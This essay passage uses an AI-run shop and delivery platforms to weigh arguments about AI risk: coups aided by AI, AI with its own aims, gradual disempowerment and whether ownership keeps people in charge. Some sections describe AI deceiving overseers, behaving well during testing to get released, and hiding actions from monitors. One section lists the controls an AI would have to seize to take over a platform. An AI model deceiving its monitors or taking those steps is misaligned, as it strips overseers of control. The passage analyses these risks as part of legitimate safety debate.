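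Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, a local news report, saw no clear purpose for the shop except to market the lab. That may be unfair to the research, but the lab does benefit from attention, and "AI fires human" attracts more of it than "start-up dismisses shop assistant". The headline of Perrigo's (2026) TIME article, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, attributes the firing to the AI, as does the OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. But the lab itself volunteered the detail that most weakens this account, which is that Luna had "needed a nudge".

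Luna did some things that neither the lab nor the goal of profit obviously called for. It stocked more candles than anything else, and Vedomosti puts this down to an unexplained fondness, not customer demand. This is the closest the case comes to a machine having a goal of its own. By the test applied to the pricing programs, it would count as one if Luna had kept ordering candles after the lab tried to stop it, but nobody reports that the lab tried. It seems more likely that Luna misjudged what customers wanted. LobsterBlog attributes Luna's leniency to the model's training. If that is right, Anthropic had some influence over how the staff were treated, though it neither employed them nor ran the shop.

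The third question, who decides the case, has different answers for the dismissal and for the weeks before it. Luna recommended the dismissal, but people at the lab chose to open the case, supplied a fact that Luna lacked and could have refused. Their approval was probably more than a formality, because they had one file to consider, while the clerk at Nadia's platform might have a thousand. If California's new law on automated dismissals had been in force, checking Luna's recommendation against the attendance record would probably have satisfied it. In the weeks before the dismissal, nobody at the lab stopped the late arrivals, and Luna decided to overlook them.

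The lab can withdraw the system, and in a sense it has done so repeatedly. The tablet in KQED's photograph shows the model name Claude Fable 5.2, so the lab has changed the model at least twice since the dismissal. Each change put a different program in charge of the staff under the same name, and the shop stayed open.

Switching Luna off without a replacement causes more trouble. The Next Web reports that two doctors who visited in June found it offline, and the employee on duty couldn't sell them anything because nobody had authorised staff to take payment. The doctors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email. The shop evidently couldn't trade for an afternoon without its software, but the lab could fix this by letting staff take cash. A delivery platform that lost its dispatchers would need much longer to recover. The lab's main loss would be the experiment, since an ordinary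 boutique with a human manager would teach it nothing and attract no press coverage.

Nadia's app could close her account on its own, even though it had almost no discretion. Luna had a great deal of discretion, which it mostly used to be lenient, but it couldn't fire anyone without human help. A courier has more to fear from the simpler program because the company has arranged for its decisions to take effect automatically.

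### The case for calling Luna the boss

One could object that this gives too much weight to a single dismissal. Most of what a boss does is ordinary direction, and Luna did nearly all of that. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name thirteen days after the opening, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. That week Luna had approved orders for tinned fish and greeting cards, changed the staff's schedules, and gone to the Board only when a checkout tool broke. The post also claims that Luna could "technically" fire people.

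A language model's description of its own independence is weak evidence, but people who worked with Luna describe something similar. Leah Stamm, Luna's main human contact and an employee of the lab that owned it, told NBC News that Luna had booked an internet installation for 8 a.m. on a Sunday without checking whether she was free, then asked her to be there.

Success, a business magazine, reports that Luna updated the handbook after seeing an employee check a phone during a quiet hour on the security cameras. It also reports that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour lower than that of a man it had hired. Other coverage doesn't confirm the pay gap. If it is true, guaranteed pay protected these women from losing their wages, but Luna still decided how much they earned.

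Comparing Luna with the depot supervisor strengthens the objection. He would have had authority over Nadia even though it came from the company. If he had also needed head office's approval to dismiss anyone, she would still have called him her boss, so it seems arbitrary to say that the same limit stops Luna from being one.

This is right but incomplete. Luna was the staff's manager in the same sense, and The Next Web's claim that every important decision followed a human prompt is too strong, since Luna chose whom to hire with no instruction more specific than to open a shop. But Luna's authority, like the supervisor's, was delegated. The lab could change Luna's instructions at any time, and the staff's duty to follow Luna would end if the lab told them to stop. Luna therefore exercised human authority by proxy, though with unusually wide freedom over how to do the job.

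Luna probably had the most control over the people it turned away. To dismiss an employee, someone had to speak to them and take them off the payroll, which gave people at the lab a chance to disagree. Turning away the computer science students required no such action, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone at the lab reviewed those rejections. The lab's promise about livelihoods therefore protected people only once Luna had chosen them.

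The same lab opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April, with an agent called Mona in charge. Fortune reports that when the café needed a barista, Mona posted the advertisement, screened résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Petersson says the arrangement has no human "decision-makers". Identity rules didn't stop Mona from choosing a barista, but they did restrict its choice of electricity supplier. Many suppliers asked for BankID, a digital proof of identity that an AI can't get, and Vedomosti reports that Mona signed a three-year fixed-price electricity contract with Vattenfall instead of finding the cheapest supplier.

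Agents can also hire people for single jobs without making them employees. Luna commissioned the shop's mural from an artist. It also tried to hire a painter for the shopfront, but chose one who was in Afghanistan, The Next Web reports. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an earlier arrangement, in which the lab had agents running seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. An agent that needed a machine restocked could ask the lab to do it for a fee. The humans then worked as the agent's contractors, but they could also switch it off.

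A painter who takes an afternoon's work from Luna can't do that, and may not have the guaranteed pay that the shop's staff have. His position is more like Nadia's, because a program gives him the task and the price, and he may have no contact with anyone at the company. If the job goes wrong, he can argue with Luna over the phone, which Nadia couldn't do with her app. But the money comes from a card in the company's name, so he may still have to find a person at Andon Labs to get paid.

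## What the answer changes in arguments about AI risk

People follow orders that reach them through software, but this predicts how they would treat a machine with aims of its own only if they also accept the software itself as an authority. News stories about Luna firing someone, or about an app closing couriers' accounts, are therefore not enough to show that because people already take orders from algorithms, they will submit to AI when it becomes more capable.

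If the authority behind today's algorithmic bosses belongs to the firm, workers' obedience doesn't show that people would submit to machines. An army officer who marched because of a telegram in 1870 was obeying the general who sent it, and nobody would have inferred that he would take orders from the telegraph itself. Nadia accepted the noodle delivery from a company that could pay her or drop her, so her acceptance is poor evidence of what she would do if a program gave her orders on nobody's behalf.

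The officer would probably have obeyed a forged telegram too, at least until he found out, so that part of the inference holds. People will do a day's work on instructions from a screen, for a sender they never meet, and in one experiment they kept a harmless rule about as often when they thought ChatGPT had chosen it. An AI giving a company's orders might therefore not meet much reluctance to work under software as such, but it would first have to gain control of those orders.

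Delegating decisions is also different from permanently losing control of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost practical influence over important decisions and have no realistic way to get it back. Depending on AI or temporarily delegating to it is not enough.

Workers' attitudes may also change. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises forecasts of a slow decline in human influence for extending current trends while leaving out conflict and organised resistance. Couriers' lawsuits and California's law on automated dismissal are early examples of this resistance. But both targeted companies, which have money to lose and directors a court can summon, so they are a limited guide to how people would resist a system with no company behind it.

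### A few people with obedient machines

Some of the main arguments about AI risk don't depend on machines having any authority. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could help a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. If AI systems could do those people's jobs, coup leaders would need far fewer people to cooperate. The researchers worried about systems openly loyal to a president or chief executive, systems with a secret built-in loyalty, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable systems.

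The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse to take part. As a rough calculation, if a plot needs ten officials and each has a one-in-five chance of refusing, it gets past all of them about 11% of the time (0.8^10). If software that always complies fills eight of the posts, the plot gets past the remaining two officials 64% of the time. Real refusals aren't independent, since one general's refusal may encourage others, but software that always complies can't encourage anyone to refuse in this way.

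The finding that Nadia's boss is her company fits this argument well, because in it people hold the authority throughout. Platform work also supports part of the argument, since a few managers in a city can direct thousands of drivers. The die-roll experiment suggested, too, that a company that replaces its supervisors with software loses people who might have refused an order.

Delivery platforms have replaced supervisors but still depend on human couriers, so deliveries would stop if every courier stayed at home. The leaders of an AI-enabled coup would have to replace soldiers as well as officers, and platform work is no evidence that they could. Platforms also remain subject to courts, whereas people who have taken over a state may control the courts.

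The remedy is to prevent anyone from having sole command of very capable AI. Developers can train their systems to refuse to help with an illegal seizure of power, whoever asks, and can let outsiders search the systems for hidden loyalties. Governments can make sure that more than one institution has access to the best systems.

### Software with aims of its own

A different fear is that the AI won't do what its owners want. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described two agency problems in any project to build a very advanced AI. The first is between the project's sponsors and the people they hire, who may be careless or have other plans. Sponsors can deal with this by the usual methods, such as vetting and supervising staff. The second is between the developers and the AI itself. The usual methods may fail here, because a capable system whose goals differed from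 its developers' might behave well during testing so that they would release it.

The Dublin platform clearly had the problem between sponsors and staff, since its directors wanted hot food and its engineers gave them short pickups. Platforms offer much less evidence of a gap between what developers want and what their software does. DoorDash's dispatch policy followed the reward its engineers set, and nobody has shown that the pricing programs would have kept prices high against their owners' wishes.

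Agents built on language models give more cause for concern. *Multi-agent systems should be treated as principal-agent problems* (2026) points out that their limited memory and hidden internal workings make it hard to see everything that affects their behaviour. Luna's lost handbook is a mild example. The paper also cites evidence that the agents may deceive their overseers when their objectives conflict. The unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents in 2026 is more relevant to this fear than anything that has happened to couriers.

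Economists have studied disobedient agents for decades, but it is unclear how much of their work applies to AI. They call what an agent gains from imperfect supervision an agency rent. If a homeowner pays a decorator £30 an hour for ten hours, but the decorator secretly works only eight, the agency rent is £60. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that fears of an AI takeover don't fit this research. He was responding to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had described AI systems that gradually gain influence until people can't recover control. Hanson thought this implied agency rents so large that people would end up far worse off than if they had never used AI. He said that anyone who expected AI to differ so radically from the agents economists had studied needed to argue for it.

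Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, put this to Christiano, who said his scenario needed only ordinary rents. In that scenario, the harm would come later, when AI systems used the wealth and influence they had built up. Principal-agent theory estimates how much an agent can extract from its principal, but it doesn't cover what the agent does with those gains.

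Carlier and Davidson also found several reasons why the theory transfers poorly. Its models rarely include an agent cleverer than the principal. After a long search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal was the less rational party. Most models assume that a court will enforce the contract and that the principal knows everything the agent could do, but the fear about advanced AI is often that it will do something nobody thought of. The results are also sensitive to small changes in the assumptions.

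They concluded that the existing research was weak evidence in either direction. New models might still help estimate the rents AI agents could extract. These rents would probably rise as tasks became more complex and fall if many copies of an AI competed for the same work.

When Nadia's dispatch program cut the price of a trip from £4.85 to £4.10, the company kept the 75p. Luna had a corporate card, but the money on it belonged to Andon Labs. The software that gives orders in workplaces today doesn't accumulate anything for itself, so these workplaces don't show even the early stage of what Christiano described.

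Addressing this fear mainly requires technical work. Developers need ways to find out what a system is pursuing, to notice when it evades supervision, and to stop it. A labour inspector could do little of this, but she could deal with most of what went wrong for Nadia.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if no person or machine tried to seize it. Economies and governments have served people fairly well, it argues, partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work, these institutions would have less reason to look after people, and those that kept people involved would lose out to competitors that didn't. The paper compares a state that relied on AI in this way to countries that live off oil revenue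 and can ignore their citizens.

People can lose influence even if nobody takes orders from a machine. If Nadia's couriers go on strike, every delivery stops. If the company had robots that made nine deliveries in ten, the same strike would stop only a tenth of them, and the company could probably wait for the couriers to give in. This could happen even if the robots did exactly what the directors wanted. Kulveit and colleagues say that people can lose influence while every AI system follows its instructions correctly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies this risk as unintentional and as the result of many agents acting at once.

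Showing that algorithmic bosses exercise human authority therefore doesn't rebut this argument. But platform work is not a good example of the process, either. The company uses software to direct couriers because it still needs them, which gives them some bargaining power. Platforms do illustrate the competitive pressure, since a company whose rivals dispatch faster can't easily go back to dispatching by telephone.

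The most common doubt about the argument is whether people would allow the outcome it predicts. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the usual defences may weaken together. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying, which makes it harder for the state to protect those workers. Jedlička objects that their account includes the feedback that makes the problem worse but leaves out the feedback that would slow it.

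*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If the AI systems were truthful and did what their owners wanted, the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would get clear warnings that they were about to lose power, and it is hard to see why they would keep competing until they lost it. This is a good objection to the claim about humanity as a whole, but Nadia isn't one of those few dozen people, so she could still lose influence.

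Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting the assets AI systems can own, and taxing the revenue they generate. They expect such rules mostly to buy time, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to avoid it.

Some measures that reduce one of these risks do little about the others or even make them worse.

| Measure | A few people seize power with AI | AI pursues its own aims | People gradually lose influence |
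|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI obey its owners more reliably | Makes it easier | Helps | Little effect |
| Train AI to refuse illegal orders, even from its owners | Helps | Helps only if the training works | Little effect |
| Require several people to approve major instructions | Helps | Little effect if the AI ignores instructions | Slows it, at a cost |
| Tax AI profits and share them out | Little effect | Little effect | Helps, but makes people depend on the state |

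The top row matters most for policy. A government that heard only about disobedient machines might focus only on making machines obedient, which would also make them useful to anyone planning a coup.

### What an AI would have to inherit

Even if humans control today's platforms, those platforms may be relevant to the fear of AI pursuing its own aims. Companies are building systems through which software can hire, direct and pay large numbers of people, and an AI that later wanted human labour could take over those systems. On this view, workers' obedience to the company is part of the danger, because they would go on obeying whoever appeared to speak for it.

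Fraudsters already exploit this habit. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of senior colleagues. He made the transfer because he thought his company wanted it, not because he accepted a machine's authority.

To take over Nadia's platform in the same way, an AI would need to gain control of several things that now belong to people or depend on them:

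1. **The program's settings.** Engineers can change its objective, retrain it or switch it off. The AI would have to remove their access or keep them from wanting to use it.
2. **The money.** The directors decide who can draw on the account that pays the couriers.
3. **The agreements.** Restaurants, couriers and the firm that rents out the servers have all made contracts with the company, and its officers can end them.
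4. **The machines.** Other firms own the servers and supply the electricity, and would cut them off if the bills went unpaid.
5. **Legal protection.** The owners could ask a court to freeze the account or return the company to them, with the police to enforce the order.

The list doesn't include a willingness to follow an app, since the couriers already have it. That willingness is the part that platform work provides evidence for, and it is probably the easiest part for an AI to obtain. An AI might also gain some of the things on the list without people losing them, for instance if it and the engineers both had the password to the program. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks what else would have to be true for people to lose power when AI gains it.

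The AI might not have to steal anything, because owners could hand these things over one by one to save trouble. An AI system can't own property under current law. But *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026), which considers an AI companion that manages a dead man's affairs, warns that the distinction between managing someone's property and having it can quickly disappear in practice.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) sees less risk in companies that AI systems run and people own. In response to the fear of disempowerment, it argues that people would keep their votes and their power to regulate AI, and that owners would probably be unwilling to let a company's assets serve an AI's private goals. This is reassuring only if the owners notice when this happens. If a dispatch program diverted 2p from each of the platform's four million deliveries a year, it would collect £80,000, less than 3% of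 a £3 million profit. An accountant might catch that, but a second AI might miss it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that an AI that checks another may share its blind spots and give people false confidence.

A comment on *AI-Enabled Coups* makes a similar connection at the level of a country. Someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust the AI with that power, and would have few people left to control it. If the AI had aims of its own, it could then act on them. A company that has dismissed all its supervisors is in a similar but less serious position.

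If an AI did gain the money, it might not need anyone to accept its authority. Nadia wanted £4.10 for the noodle delivery, and she might well have taken it from a stranger. Many people do honest work for clients they know nothing about. Whether today's platforms could lead to a powerful AI therefore depends less on whether workers learn to obey than on who controls the payments.

### Would ownership keep people in charge?

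*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* defends a version of the hopeful view that people will control advanced AI because they will own it. It argues that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and shares, and those owners are human. Even if AI systems did earn wages, competition between cheap copies might keep wages low, and governments could tax them. The owners could then have AI invest their money for them.

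In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge (2024) disagrees. Europe's landed aristocracy owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but lost its dominance within a century or two. The new wealth came from factories and railways, and much of it went to people who had started with little. Millidge expects advanced AI to create new kinds of capital in the same way, and doubts that today's owners could invest in all of them. He also expects independent AI agents to keep some of the gains from their deals with owners, because an owner who can't tell what a deal is worth to an agent can't charge the full amount. The agents could save and invest those gains.

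If AI agents kept even a little of what they earn, it could matter a great deal if their savings grew faster than everyone else's. Suppose people have £100 of capital for every £1 that AI agents have. If both grow at 5% a year, people will keep 99% of the total. If the agents' capital grows at 15% while people's grows at 5%, the agents will have more than people after 51 years. But if everything an agent earns belongs to its owner, both legally and in practice, the agents will have no capital to grow.

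A commenter on Millidge's essay made much the same point about the aristocrats. They had to rely on industrialists and workers who pursued their own interests. The commenter argued that if those people had been fully devoted to making the aristocrats richer, the aristocrats would have kept their share. So ownership would protect people from AI with its own aims mainly if developers had already made AI do what its owners want. The historical comparison is also loose, because the aristocrats' power went to other humans, some of whom already had votes or property.

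Even then, ownership may keep only a few people in charge. In *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (December 2024), the blogger L Rudolf L argued that AI that replaces labour would entrench those who already have power and weaken society's incentive to care about everyone else. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a response to one of his essays, explains how this could freeze the distribution of wealth. If AI did all the work, nobody could get rich by starting a business, and if everyone had equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes would grow at the same rate.

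In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that inequality would keep growing. Until now, they say, saving by the rich has partly limited inequality by raising wages, because more hammers make each hammer less useful and each worker more valuable. Once robots can use the hammers, saving no longer raises wages in this way. The rich also tend to save more and have access to better investments, so almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the start, or to their heirs. Trammell and Patel cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently over 0.9 for shares in public companies, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

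Trammell and Patel therefore favour a steep tax on capital, coordinated worldwide so that owners couldn't avoid it by moving their robots abroad. They find it hard to deny that capital will one day do all the work, though they make no claim about when. Their forecast also depends on property rights lasting, an assumption critics have attacked. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology writer Ben Thompson finds it contradictory to imagine that AI will dominate everything while property law stays the same. In *Dos Capital*, another reply, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on false, unstated assumptions.

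Thompson's criticism is fair if the AI has aims of its own. A share certificate is useful because courts and police enforce it, and a machine that could defy them would have no reason to respect the certificate. If the AI is obedient, there is no contradiction, and property law could last as long as the people in charge wanted. Ownership would then leave humans in control, as its defenders say. But Nadia owns a bicycle and rents her flat, so she would have no share in that control unless the owners had to answer to voters like her.

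### Does the distinction matter?

Some critics think talk of machines ruling people mainly benefits the companies that own the machines. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, known for an earlier critique of large language models, responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They said the letter should have addressed the exploitative practices of AI companies instead of imaginary digital minds.

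On the evidence from workplaces, they are largely right. A regulator who mistook Nadia's 4.60 rule for the work of a machine outside human control might fund years of research into controlling AI instead of writing to the directors. The Chinese streaming agencies made money by blaming the algorithm for their own demands.

But holding the company responsible isn't always enough. Imagine that a court orders Nadia's platform to reopen the accounts of couriers who lost them over late food. If the directors have kept the rule because it saves money, a large enough fine will persuade them to have an engineer delete it. Suppose instead that the engineer has already deleted the rule, and the program is closing accounts by another route and hiding this from its monitors. Then the directors can't comply even if they want to. The fine may make other companies more careful, but to protect the couriers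 that week, the court needs somebody who can cut the program off from the accounts and the payroll.

Other critics say that the distinction makes no difference to the worker. Nadia can't pay her rent on Friday whether the company's directors closed her account or a program did it for reasons of its own. She may never find out which it was, and if the software doesn't accept her explanation, it doesn't help her that someone owns it. The critics are right about the harm, because identifying who holds authority doesn't make a dismissal any less painful or unfair.

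The answer does affect what a courier can do next. Suppose two platforms both close couriers' accounts at a rating of 4.60. Directors run the first. The second is a company with no members, of the kind Shawn Bayern described, with a program that nobody can change. Couriers at the first can strike, sue or go to a newspaper, and the directors can agree to a lower minimum, much as Foodinho agreed to higher pay. At the second, nobody could sign an agreement or carry it out, so couriers would do better to ask a court to freeze the company's bank account and pay them what they were owed before shutting it down.
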